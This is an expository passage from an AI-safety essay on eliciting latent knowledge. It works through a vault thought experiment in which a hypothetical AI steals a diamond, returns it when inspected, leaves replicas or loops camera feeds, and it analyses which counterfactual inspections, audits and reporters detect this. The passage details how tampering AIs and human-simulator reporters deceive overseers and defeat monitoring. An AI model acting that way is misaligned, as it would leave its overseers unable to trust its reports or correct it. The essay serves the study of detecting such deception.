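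The owner also has to decide whether "what Alice would have seen" means the light that reaches her eyes, what she believes, or what she writes in her report. The report is useless if the AI can alter it. The light is probably the easiest to find in a model of points in space, but the owner must then specify which patterns of light count as seeing a diamond.

The description needs a counterpart in the AI's variables, with a list of which variables to change, keep and recalculate. If the owner found that counterpart by search, she should record what kinds of map she allowed, because a match means little without that record. If she also wants to ask about a touch or a laboratory test, each needs its own description. For the laboratory test, she would have to suppose that the jeweller sees the booking and the AI doesn't.

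Small physical effects can still cause trouble. If Alice's head casts a shadow that the vault's camera picks up, then placing her at the slot changes a signal that the description keeps fixed. The owner has to choose between a counterfactual in which the camera misses a shadow it should record and one in which the AI may notice Alice.

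## How do the answers change from one kind of tampering to another?

Even the most careful description of an inspection can give a wrong answer, depending on what the AI has done to the vault. The calculations so far have mostly used a single theft. The five cases below are that theft, two harder kinds of tampering, and two vaults with an honest AI, since the owner also needs to avoid false alarms.

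In every case, a guard stands at the vault door at noon but doesn't try it on the actual day. Let V be 1 if someone tries the door, so V = R or N. In the first four cases, whoever tries the door gets in, so I = V. In the fifth, the AI works the lock. The AI still expects a visitor only if an audit is scheduled (K = R), and on the actual day R and N are both 0. S is now 1 if the inspector sees something that looks like a diamond.

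| Case | What the AI does | Equations | Diamond at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| theft | takes the diamond at ten unless it expects a visitor | A = 1 − K; D = 1 − A; S = D | gone |
| return | steals in the same way, but puts the diamond back if someone tries the door | A = 1 − K; B = A and V; D = (1 − A) or B; S = D | gone |
| replica | steals in the same way, and leaves a replica that fools the eye | A = 1 − K; F = A; D = 1 − A; S = D or F | gone |
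| thief | bolts the roof hatch when a thief comes | H = T; D = 0 only if T = 1 and H = 0; S = D | there |
| doorkeeper | guards the diamond and unlocks the door for anyone who tries it | U = V; I = V and U; D = 1; S = D | there |

In the thief case, a thief actually came, so T and H are both 1. Under each reading, we suppose that someone tries the door, but we treat the AI differently.

### When the diamond is gone

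The theft case is the original vault, so the earlier results carry over. The guard finds an empty pedestal on the nearest-world, intervention and fixed-acts readings, because A is already 1 and V doesn't appear in A's equation. If the AI is forewarned or inactive, she sees the diamond, though it is really gone. Backtracking with a fresh draw from the prior gives the wrong answer 85 per cent of the time.

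These answers assume the guard is close enough that the AI gets no warning. Otherwise, the nearest-world reading can fail too. They also assume that more than her impulse may differ from the actual day, since otherwise backtracking gives the right answer.

In the return case, the visit changes the diamond's location. With A = 1 and V = 1, B is 1, so the diamond is back on the pedestal when she looks, and the nearest-world and intervention readings both give the wrong answer. Backtracking is wrong whatever weights we use, because the AI puts the diamond back for an impulsive visitor and never takes it on an audit day. Forewarning the AI or making it inactive also fails, because the diamond then stays in place from the start. Only holding the AI's acts fixed gives the right answer. The AI didn't put the diamond back at noon on the actual day, so B stays at 0 and she sees an empty pedestal.

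That success depends on describing an act by what the machinery does rather than by the rule the AI follows. The equations also assume that the AI is faster than the guard. If the AI needs ten seconds and the guard sees the pedestal after two seconds, the nearest-world and intervention readings give the right answer.

With the replica, every reading fails for the same reason. Since D = 1 − A and F = A, the equation S = D or F gives S = 1 whether A is 0 or 1. She sees the real diamond if the AI didn't steal it and the replica if it did.

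The readings still differ in which stone she inspects. She inspects the replica on the nearest-world, intervention and fixed-acts readings, so an inspection that could detect replicas, with S = D, would give the right answer. She inspects the real diamond on the forewarned and inactive readings, so no test of the stone could reveal that the diamond is gone in the actual world. The backtracking reading would do as badly as it does in the theft case.

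### When the diamond is there

In the thief case, the AI bolted the hatch and the thief left before noon. Neither H nor D depends on V, so the guard sees the diamond on the nearest-world, intervention and fixed-acts readings. Forewarning makes no difference, because this AI bolts the hatch whether or not it expects a visitor. Backtracking may change whether a thief came, but the AI bolts the hatch whenever one comes. An inactive AI wouldn't have bolted the hatch, so the thief would have taken the diamond and the guard would have seen an empty pedestal.

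These verdicts assume that the guard doesn't let the thief in when she opens the door. The verdict for the forewarned case also assumes that an honest AI doesn't change its routine for visitors. A cautious one might move the diamond to a floor safe before a visitor arrived, and the visitor would then see an empty pedestal even though the diamond is in plain view on ordinary days.

In the doorkeeper case, trying the door makes the AI unlock it, so on four readings the guard gets in and sees the diamond. If we hold the AI's acts fixed, U stays at 0 because the AI had no reason to unlock the door at noon. The guard can't get in, so S has no value and we get no answer. The inactive reading fails in the same way.

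We could avoid this by forcing I itself to 1, which puts her inside a locked vault. Both readings would then correctly give "a diamond", as long as she can see with the door shut. So "no answer" depends on her having to come in through the door. The inactive verdict also depends on the door staying locked when the AI does nothing. If a spring opens the lock whenever the AI is off, she can walk in.

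### The verdicts together

| Reading | Theft | Return | Replica | Thief | Doorkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearest world | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| intervention, AI free to react | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| acts held fixed | right | right | wrong | right | no answer |
| forewarned | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| backtracking | probably wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |
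| inactive | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no answer |

The forewarned reading gives the answer "a diamond" in all five cases, so it is right only when the diamond is there, which makes it no more accurate than a looped camera feed. Backtracking is hardly better, since it might give a different answer only in the case of the theft.

The inactive reading is wrong every time it gives an answer, because in those four cases the AI's own actions determined whether the diamond stayed. The owner can't get correct answers just by reversing them, though, because the inactive reading is right on a day when the AI steals nothing and no thief comes.

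Holding the AI's acts fixed gives three right answers, as many as letting it react, but it fails in different cases. It detects the AI that puts the diamond back. In the doorkeeper case it gives no answer, while letting the AI react gives a false assurance that the diamond is there. Someone guarding a diamond would probably prefer no answer. But in a building like the SmartVault, where an AI works all the actuators, the AI may control every way in, and then holding its acts fixed would hardly ever give an answer.

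The supposed case should keep the theft and the bolted hatch, because they determined where the diamond was. It should leave out the return, which happens only because someone came to look. Keeping whatever the AI did before the inspection and cancelling whatever it does in response would give these results, but in the doorkeeper case it would also cancel the unlocking, which we should allow. On a day when the AI has stolen the diamond, the equation B = A and V reduces to B = V, and the equation for unlocking is U = V. The return and the unlocking then have the same trigger, happen at the same moment and were absent on the actual day. The only relevant difference is that B affects the diamond and U affects the door.

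### Shy chameleons

Philosophers of colour have a similar problem. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, discusses the view that being a certain colour is a disposition to look a certain way. On the simplest version, a thing is green just when it would look green if someone viewed it. Johnston imagines a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but senses when someone is about to view it and instantly blushes red. In the dark, the chameleon is green even though it would look red if someone viewed it.

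He adds that our eyes contain something similar. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the retina's rods, is crimson in near darkness, but light bleaches it yellow and then transparent. We know it is crimson because we can see it in light too weak to bleach it. The owner of a vault would likewise want an inspection too slight for the AI to react to.

Johnston calls the chameleon's trick "altering", and the AI that returns the diamond is also altering. In "mimicking", something else produces the expected result. A gold chalice isn't fragile, but it would shatter when dropped if an angel had decided to break it. The replica is a mimic because the visitor sees what she would see if the diamond were there, but for another reason. In "masking", something blocks the result, as when packing inside a fragile glass keeps it from breaking. A steel cover over a diamond would mask it from a visitor.

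He repairs this by saying that a thing has a disposition if it has intrinsic features that would produce the result "oddities aside", where the oddities are altering, mimicking and masking. The owner could similarly say that the diamond is in the vault if, tampering aside, a visitor would see it. But the definition of tampering already refers to the fact, so we can't use that definition here without knowing which fact we mean.

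Johnston avoids this by defining the oddities by whether their cause lies outside the thing. He counts the chameleon's shyness as external to its skin. A vault's boundary is less clear. If the vault includes its AI, then the vault really is disposed to show visitors a diamond in the return case. If the boundary encloses only the pedestal and whatever is on it, the AI is outside, but then we have already picked out the fact we wanted the inspection to define.

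### Keeping the fact as it was

David Lewis proposed a different repair in 1997, in response to C. B. Martin's example of a dead wire that becomes live when a conductor touches it. As *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* states it, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property because of which it would give the response if we tested it and it kept that property. If Martin's wire stayed dead when the conductor touched it, no current would flow. A fuller statement in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* requires the thing to keep the property until some later time, which in the vault would be when the visitor has finished looking.

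For the vault, we would set V to 1 and hold D at its actual value. The visitor then sees an empty pedestal in the theft and return cases and a diamond in the thief and doorkeeper cases. She still mistakes the replica for the diamond, but this choice gives four right answers out of five, more than any row of the table.

But the owner needs to know D to do this calculation, and D is what she was asking about, since the property to keep in the vault is the diamond's presence. Someone analysing fragility doesn't have this problem, because the property the glass has to keep is its microscopic structure, which we can describe without the word "fragile".

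Keeping the diamond where it is also doesn't protect the visitor. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines that if he and a certain disc came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. He points out that in cases like Martin's, coming together might change his dispositions, the disc's or both. Similarly, an AI could leave the pedestal empty and release a gas that makes people see diamonds.

### Can we sort the AI's actions?

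The owner might try to get the same result without using D. She could hold fixed only the AI's actions that affect where the diamond is, rather than the location itself, and let the AI react in every other way. A stays at 1 and B at 0, so she gets the right answer in the theft and return cases. H stays at 1, so she also gets the right answer in the thief case. U can still change, so the doorkeeper lets the guard in.

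The answer is still wrong only for the replica. The owner can correct it by adding an instruction to undo any action that affects how things look without affecting the diamond. Putting the replica on the pedestal is such an action. With A = 1 and F = 0, the equation S = D or F gives 0, so the visitor sees an empty pedestal, and all five answers are now right.

But to sort the actions, the owner has to know which ones move the diamond, which only change how things look, and which only help someone see. The inspection was supposed to supply this distinction between fact and appearance. Sorting by time doesn't remove the need for it. If she keeps everything the AI did before 11:59 and lets it react afterwards, she is back to the intervention reading, and the AI returns the diamond. Sorting by trigger doesn't help either, because the door triggers both the return and the unlocking.

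The sorting also depends on the question. Placing the replica on the pedestal only affects appearances if the owner asks whether there is a diamond in the vault, but it determines the true answer if she asks whether there is anything on the pedestal.

The repair is therefore circular as a definition, but it may still be useful as a method, because the owner can know which actions could affect the diamond without knowing where it is today. Suppose she has studied the building and knows that only one robot arm can reach the pedestal. She can hold the arm's movements fixed and let the AI do everything else, without knowing whether the arm took the diamond this morning. She then learns something new from the inspection. This works if she understands the vault's machinery. She doesn't understand the SmartVault's, so she would have to ask the AI which of its own actions could affect the diamond,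 and a human simulator would answer as an uninformed human would.

Some actions don't fit into a single category. Suppose one electrical pulse both unlocks the door and puts the diamond back. If we hold the pulse fixed, nobody can get in, and if we allow it, the visitor sees the diamond. We would have to let the pulse unlock the door but block its effect on the pedestal, as in the path-specific method described earlier. The owner then has to sort each action's effects as well as the actions themselves.

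Other people may also react to the inspection. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Suppose he waits outside at noon and takes the diamond at half past twelve, and the question is what a human would have seen at one o'clock. If a guard had spent that hour in the vault, the robber would have stayed away and she would have seen the diamond at one, even though it was actually gone by then. Holding all the AI's actions fixed doesn't prevent this mistake, because the robber changes his plans. The owner would have to hold fixed everything that anyone does to the diamond.

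### Asking why it looks that way

In the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that seems to keep people safe and happy. Different causal histories would leave the same recording. In the one we would naturally believe, the AI met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded them. The table below lists the alternatives given in the report. The right-hand column, which is not from the report, describes what someone would find if she visited unannounced and could only look.

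| What has gone wrong | What a visitor would find |
|---|---|
| the data don't come from the camera | the real scene |
| the camera's light detectors have failed | the real scene |
| the camera points at a moving picture of a human | the picture |
| the camera shows automata that look human | what seem to be humans |
| the humans are actors trained to look happy | what seem to be happy humans |
| tiny computers control some of the original humans' neurons | the original humans, behaving normally |

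The list is ordered from the recording back to the people themselves. Going to look exposes the first three kinds of tampering, because the visitor doesn't rely on the data or the camera, but it doesn't expose the last three, which resemble the replica. In the last one, even a medical check of who these people are would find nothing wrong.

According to Christiano and colleagues, the scene in each alternative looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it look normal. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if someone made sure it did. They would therefore ask why the image looks the way it does. They don't much care whether a ship is still the same ship after people have gradually replaced its parts, but they do care why it still looks the same. If someone secretly swaps a chair for one chosen to look identical, saying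 that it is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it would be plainly wrong.

The AI doesn't have to explain the trick. They would accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the AI doesn't give the ordinary explanation when it is false. When it is unclear what something is, they suggest asking "why" again. For example, an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from another plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. An object that an AI built atom by atom doesn't have that history, though it may be hard to say whether it counts as a strawberry.

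This question helps in the cases where the inspection readings did worst. The answer to "what would she have seen?" is "a diamond" in all three, but for different reasons. In the return case, the AI put the diamond back when the visitor tried the door. In the replica case, the AI chose a stone to match. In the doorkeeper case, the diamond has been there all along.

The thief case becomes harder, however. In its follow-up report on whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, the Alignment Research Center considers three ways the diamond could appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. The Center concedes that if the training examples contain no robberies, its method may flag a successful defence as readily as tampering. An AI that bolted the hatch could then set off a false alarm, although every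 reading of the inspection except the inactive one gives the right answer in this case.

The follow-up's tentative answer uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody comes, or if the defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with both sensors, he produces each reading separately, and their causal histories don't overlap at the diamond. The method would find the earliest point where the two histories overlap and check whether it is the usual one. The Alignment Research Center had mostly put this idea on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

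If it worked, the owner could sort the AI's actions without assuming the distinction she needs. Bolting the hatch affects both sensors through the diamond, while looping the feed affects only the camera. But two sensors might not catch a replica. If it matched the diamond's weight and appearance, both readings would again trace back to the object on the pedestal, and she would need another sensor that responds to a property the replica doesn't share with the diamond.

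## Can such answers be trained or checked against real inspections?

The owner can install a real sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and read it. She can't install every sensor she might want or visit every day, but she could train a model on the readings and visits she does have, then ask it about the days when nobody looked. Whether that works depends on which counterfactual the model learns.

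### Hidden sensors and imaginary ones

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") examines several ideas of this kind. In the simplest, the owner installs a second sensor and never has the AI's predictor forecast its readings. She shows them only to the humans who label the training data, who may then notice tampering that the camera missed. Machine-learning researchers hold back some data for a similar reason, to test a model on examples it hasn't adapted to. This proposal needs no counterfactual because the hidden sensor gives actual readings, but it works only if the AI is unaware of the sensor.

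The Center worries that training would produce a better human simulator instead of a direct translator. The new simulator would predict the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden one, and report what a human would conclude from the full set. That might take little extra computation. The AI might detect the sensor or infer its likely location from what the owner has done before. If the location is uncertain, the AI can still predict what a sensor there would show and what a human would conclude from it. For example, with a hidden scale under the pedestal, the simulator would report the theft of a diamond if the scale was left empty, but not if the thief left a replica of the right weight.

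A more ambitious proposal is to place sensors at random and train a model, which the Center calls Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The owner could then describe sensors that nobody has installed and show a human the predicted readings. Christiano and colleagues count a human visitor as a kind of sensor, so Predict+ could also answer "what would a human have seen?"

One of the Center's two objections is that every description in training matches a sensor that somebody really built. If the owner then describes a sensor whose absence the model can infer, the model may treat the description as evidence that someone typed it into the dataset and that something odd has happened to the data. The Center finds this quite plausible for a predictor that models the world well, because the intended answer requires reasoning about a physically impossible situation, and no earlier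 question did. In the terms of the three accounts, the owner wants an intervention that adds the sensor and leaves the rest of the day unchanged, but her training data only reward the model for getting conditional probabilities right.

The vault example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the company puts a scale under the pedestal on one day in ten, chosen at random, and the AI always notices the scale and leaves the diamond alone. Every scale reading in the training data then shows the diamond's weight. A model that always answers "the diamond's weight" makes no errors in training, and it gives the same answer on a day with no scale and an empty pedestal.

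The other objection concerns an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If the imaginary sensor had existed, the AI would have found it too, so the Center suggests that the tampered reading may be the correct answer. That is correct if the AI is free to react, but the owner wants the AI's actions held fixed. Nothing in Predict+'s training data indicates this, because the AI was free to react to every installed sensor.

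A contestant in the Center's prize competition on these problems replied that another AI could write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor. The model could then predict what would happen if someone followed them, so the sensor would exist in the predicted world. The contestant also suggested sensors that combine an action with a recording, such as having a bystander walk into the diamond's room while a camera films what happens to them. One more AI would choose the sensors most likely to make a human reject the plan, and explain in under five pages how to interpret their readings together.

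This partly answers the objection about impossible sensors but strengthens the one about tampering. Someone has to enter the building with tools and parts, so the AI gets as much warning as it did from the guard with a three-hour drive. The bystander is simply an inspector, so the owner still has to say how the visit comes about and what the AI may do in response. The contestant also doubted that an army of tiny machines could take over a room without some tiny sensor detecting it first. That doubt may well be right for any machines we can foresee, but the Center claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

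### Asking another AI to design the inspection

The owner could also wait until the AI has acted, then ask a different AI for an experiment that would show whether something is wrong. For example, it might show her how to build an X-ray machine that reveals the room is empty. This would be a real inspection of the vault, but it could still fail if the first AI has tampered with the tools used in the experiment or the instruments that record the result.

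Tampering can also happen during the experiment itself. An AI that has to produce evidence of a problem might fake it in a normal vault, and if it can do this in any vault, an alarming result doesn't show that anything was wrong before the test. One response is to count steps, on the assumption that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking the signs of it. The Alignment Research Center gives a case where this assumption fails. Suppose that after an AI has spent 10N + 100 steps tampering, it takes N steps to undo the work and expose it. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes only 10 steps. But tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps, so once the AI has spent more than 1,100 steps, exposing its work can take longer than faking a problem in an untouched vault, and the step count makes the heavily tampered vault look safer than the untouched one.

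Other proposals change the AI's actions instead of adding an inspection. An AI that puts a false picture on the screen presumably has to specify that picture somewhere. If it had specified a slightly different picture, the screen might have shown something physically impossible, and a human would have noticed. So the owner could reject any plan that closely resembles a plan for visible tampering.

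The Center's counterexample is an AI that first commits itself to its next 50,000 actions by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors if it departs from them. Suppose changing action 34,279 would otherwise have made the tampering visible. When we change it, the device cuts the power and no tampering happens. The owner again has to choose what may react to the change. If she lets the device react, she learns nothing about the tampering. To see the impossible picture, she would have to change the action and keep the power on.

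### What does it take for the AI to know?

All these schemes assume that the predictor knows something it hasn't reported. Christiano and colleagues set aside the problem of specifying counterfactuals, but one of their informal criteria for knowledge depends on one. Suppose the AI gives one answer but knows that another is better. By this criterion, its outputs should score much better in the actual world, where the other answer is right, than in "some kind of counterfactual" where the answer it gave is right. A feature of its computation that reliably tracks the relevant fact should also explain the higher score. They don't specify the kind of counterfactual.

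In the looped vault, the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond. We can test whether the forecast would have scored worse had the diamond been on its pedestal, but the result depends on which counterfactual we choose. If we put the diamond back by intervention and leave the loop running, the footage and the score stay the same, so the forecast gives no evidence that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. If we instead backtrack to a day with an audit, there is no loop, and the forecast scores slightly worse because live footage differs from an old recording in small ways, such as dust drifting past the lens.

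On the intervention reading, this predictor passes the test for knowing about the tampering, because stopping the loop and changing nothing else would put an empty pedestal on the screen and make the forecast badly wrong. It still fails the test for knowing about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues don't treat their criteria as necessary for knowledge, so the predictor may know about both. But an owner who used the criterion to decide which questions a reporter should answer correctly would first have to choose a reading.

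They use counterfactuals again when they sketch how people might use honest answers to guide a powerful AI. The AI would have to say how a person would answer a question next week if the AI took one action now and another later. They are unsure whether this is reasonable to ask, but think it might be, because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider such cases anyway. That reason doesn't extend to an imaginary inspection. A planner has to predict the results of its own actions, but it may never need to know what a visitor would have seen on a day when nobody came.

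### Demski's two routes to truth

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski addresses the question of meaning that these proposals leave open. He starts from the view that a belief is true when it corresponds to the world, and asks what that correspondence is. For a long time he thought it was counterfactual. On that view, a computer model of a hurricane corresponds to the hurricane if the effects of changing the air pressure at one point in the model match the effects of making the same change in the real storm.

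He found that this fails for models that infer causes from their effects. A predictor might infer from scratches on the vault door that someone forced it. In the world, the forcing caused the scratches, but the predictor works out the forcing from the scratches, so changing its conclusion about the forcing doesn't change its representation of the scratches. The causal structure of its computation therefore doesn't match that of the world.

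So Demski considered requiring the reporter not only to answer questions but also to show how to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if an answer had been different. This would let the owner intervene inside the AI's model. If the reporter says that the diamond is in the vault, she can tell it to suppose that the diamond is gone, ask about the scale, the camera and the visitor, and check its answers against her own understanding of cause and effect.

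A dishonest reporter can pass this test, as Demski himself pointed out. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the 197 proposals the competition received, describes how. The reporter uses a small part of the predictor's state as a notepad. When the owner asks it to suppose that the diamond is gone, the smallest change to the state that meets the request is a note saying so. The reporter reads the note, simulates how a human would reason from it, and gives answers that are fully consistent with each other. It can say what an inspector would have seen in any number of imagined cases without using anything the predictor has computed about the diamond.

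Demski noticed that such a reporter looks suspicious because it always reads the same part of the predictor. One might therefore require the answer to each question to depend on its own fixed part. The Center doubts that this is possible in general. For example, a predictor might keep a running list of facts, and where it stores a given fact could depend on which others it recorded earlier.

His other route uses probability, so that we can trust a reporter's statement that the diamond is there if the statement is highly correlated with the diamond's being there. In *ELK Thought Dump*, he adds that we must distinguish a high correlation in the training data from a high correlation once the system is in use. The distinction matters in the vault whose AI returns the diamond when someone tries the door. The diamond is on its pedestal at noon on exactly the days when someone comes, so a reporter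 that always says "the diamond is there" is right on every inspected day but on only 11.8 per cent of all days.

Demski avoids depending on inspected days by imagining a much larger probability model that covers both the outside world and every step of the predictor's computation. We would answer a question by calculating the probability of each answer given those steps. He argues that if the probabilities came from ideal human reasoning, no other reporter could do better in a way that humans would have reason to trust. We could ask directly where the diamond is, without imagining a visitor. But the model would already have to relate unfamiliar ways of representing the world to human questions, which he says is most of the original problem.

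### Checking a few days at random

The owner can make some of the inspections real. In posts from the mid-2010s, Christiano described a scheme called counterfactual oversight, in which a random device picks a small share of cases, humans evaluate them carefully, and the system learns from their evaluations. In all other cases, the system does whatever it expects the humans would have approved if the device had picked that case.

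For the vault, suppose a random number sends a guard in at noon on one day in a hundred. The antecedent is now "had the number picked today", which names the cause of the visit. Because the number has nothing to do with the audit schedule, the chance that the guard sees a diamond is 10 per cent whether we learn that the number picked today or force it to, given no other evidence about the day. For ordinary inspections, the chance was 85 per cent if we learned that one happened and 10 per cent if we forced one. Backtracking also gives 10 per cent for the random visit, provided that only the number may change.

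So randomisation largely settles the dispute over how the visit comes about, as long as the AI can't predict the number. The dispute over what the AI may do once the guard arrives remains, because the AI can always react during a real visit. No audit can show what a guard would have seen if the AI had been unable to react.

A clean record of random visits is evidence that visitors rarely find the pedestal empty, but it may be empty far more often when nobody visits. Suppose 300 random visits all find the diamond. If the AI stole it on 1 per cent of days, regardless of visits, the chance of such a clean record would be about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300), so the owner might conclude that thefts are rarer than that. But an AI that steals every day unless it foresees a visit, and that foresees 99 per cent of visits, has the same chance of a clean record. If it foresees 99.9 per cent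 of them, the chance rises to 74 per cent, although the pedestal is empty on almost every day without a visit.

At one visit every hundred days, 300 visits would also take the owner about 82 years. Random checks are more practical for a system that makes thousands of small decisions a day, where no single mistake does much harm. They are less useful for protecting a single diamond, since the guard may come after it is gone for good. Frequent enough checks could deter the thefts, as they did with the AI that read the company's inspection rule, and the reports would then also be right about the days without a visit.

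### What can random inspections leave open?

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what we can learn by watching, intervention covers what happens when we act, and counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a case that has already gone another way. Write S₁ for what a visitor sees when we force I to 1. The original vault then gives a different answer at each level:

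| Level | Question | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| association | When someone visits, how often is there a diamond? | P(S = 1 given I = 1) | 85 per cent |
| intervention | If we sent someone in on any day, how often would there be a diamond? | P(S₁ = 1) | 10 per cent |
| counterfactual | On a day when nobody came, would a visitor have seen one? | P(S₁ = 1 given I = 0) | 0 |

The owner's question belongs to the third level. In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from a lower level generally can't settle questions at a higher one. For almost every causal model, there is another that matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on something higher up. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random, in the way the theorem specifies, has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem applies to data with no further assumptions, and someone who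 already knows part of the causal structure can often work out more.

A fair coin is enough to show how this affects inspections. Let U be the result of a coin toss that nobody sees, X be 1 if someone inspects, and Y be 1 if the diamond is on its pedestal at noon. The company chooses at random whether to inspect. In one vault, Y = U, so the toss alone decides where the diamond is. In the other, Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The AI there reverses the result of the toss whenever someone inspects:

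| X | U | Diamond there if Y = U | Diamond there if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no |

In both vaults, inspectors find the diamond half the time, and a hidden scale would show it there on half of the uninspected days. So no amount of this kind of auditing can distinguish the vaults. But on an uninspected day when the diamond was on its pedestal (U = 1), an inspector would have seen the diamond in the first vault and an empty pedestal in the second.

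The audits give the right frequency for how often the diamond is missing in both vaults, even the one where the AI reacts to every visit. An insurer who wants that frequency could rely on them, but an owner could not use them to grade a reporter's answer for last Tuesday.

More lopsided figures leave less room for disagreement, as they did for Ann and Bob's party. If random visitors find a pedestal empty 90 per cent of the time, and a hidden scale shows it empty on 90 per cent of the other days, then on a day when the scale shows it empty, the chance that a visitor would have found it empty is again at least 89 per cent. If both figures were 100 per cent, the audits would settle the counterfactual. That case is one of the theorem's exceptions, and an AI with a simple fixed habit could well be an example.

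The owner can also check whether the diamond moves when someone opens the door, if she has trustworthy readings of the pedestal at both 11:59 and noon. In the vault with the xor rule, it would move every time unless the AI knew about the visit in advance. Or she might know that nothing in the building can reach the pedestal in under an hour, which would rule out that vault without any data.

Some third-level questions allow a direct experiment. In *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), Arvind Raghavan and Elias Bareinboim provide an algorithm that decides whether an experimenter can physically sample any given counterfactual probability, given that nobody can go back and put the same case through a different condition. The algorithm requires a causal diagram and a list of the actions the experimenter can take.

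The company could sample the last row of the table of levels. It would wait until noon to see whether anyone was about to go in, and send a guard on some of the days when nobody was. The guards would always find an empty pedestal, which matches the calculated answer of 0. If the company sent guards on completely random days instead, the sample would include audit days and the result would be 10 per cent.

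No experiment can record where the diamond would be at noon on a given day both with a visit and without one, because either someone goes in or nobody does. An owner who wants to know whether the AI puts the diamond back for visitors needs both outcomes, so she has to rely on an earlier reading, such as the one at 11:59, or on what she knows about the machinery.

### Learning to predict the inspector

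Suppose the owner trains a reporter on the inspectors' findings. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse this kind of training with causal influence diagrams, causal models that also include an agent's decisions and the score it receives. In this case, the agent's decision is its answer to a question about a variable, such as whether the sun is shining.

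They separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time may honestly give a wrong offside decision when they are mistaken. A referee is also honest if he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes.

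An agent is "robustly capable" if it gives the best-scoring answers under every change in circumstances. For example, if a robustly capable weather reporter is scored on the real weather and learns that its station's wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other instruments. Under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. This is encouraging because inspectors, who can't check what the AI believes, could test its honesty by checking whether its answers are true.

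According to one theorem, if the inspector who evaluates answers makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent will answer dishonestly in those cases, because matching the inspector's verdict scores better. A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

In the vault where the AI leaves a replica, suppose the reporter can tell from the AI's actions that the stone is a fake, but the guard mistakes it for the diamond with probability q. The answer "gone" then matches the guard's report with probability 1 − q, and "there" matches it with probability q. If q is 0.4, the honest answer, "gone", still scores best, even though the guard is wrong 40% of the time. If q is 0.6, "there" scores best, and training on more of her reports reinforces that false answer. So an owner can tolerate a careless inspector more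 easily than one who usually falls for a particular trick.

The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any one of the agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances over the others. Training may then produce an "evaluation simulator" instead of an honest agent. The simulator tells the evaluator what she would believe.

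The proof compares a goal that rewards an answer for being the best guess about the truth with one that rewards it for matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore fully capable in training, and an indifferent method might select it. Outside training, the agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

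Inspections fit this pattern closely. Suppose guards come at random, can't be fooled and always report correctly. On days without an inspection, the humans see only the looped screen, so they would say the diamond is there. An honest reporter says where the diamond is. A second reporter repeats the guard's finding on inspected days and the viewer's opinion on the rest. A third always says what a guard would have found. All three are correct on every inspected day. On an uninspected day in the original vault, the third agrees with the honest one, so the counterfactual inspection standard would be a good one to have learned. But if the AI puts the diamond back whenever someone visits, the third reporter is wrong on almost every uninspected day. Inspecting ten times as many days wouldn't distinguish the three, because every label would still come from an inspected day, when they all agree.

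The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because it shows that a dishonest reporter may result but not how likely that is. It also depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which need not hold for a method that examines the reporter's internal workings or prefers simple reporters to complicated ones. A preference for simplicity could favor either honest or dishonest reporters, though, since a human simulator might be simpler than a direct translator.

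Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem of translating between different concepts doesn't arise. They cover only questions about the value of a variable, which excludes "what would a human have seen?" unless someone first turns it into such a question. The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the agent's decision affects only its score. A reporter that only answers questions can meet that condition, but an AI that also works the robot arm can't, because it could make its answer true.

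The owner might try to get around the theorem by extrapolating from inspectors of increasing skill. She could train on reports from guards who glance at the stone, then guards who touch it, then jewellers, and ask what a perfect inspector would report. The Alignment Research Center discusses such proposals and doubts that they would produce true answers. The model might learn to imitate an inspector who is somewhat better than any in the data but still misses some kinds of tampering. If the owner labels each report with the inspector's skill and then asks for a report at a level no real inspector could have, the model faces the same difficulty as Predict+ with a sensor that doesn't exist.

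### Experiments with tampered measurements

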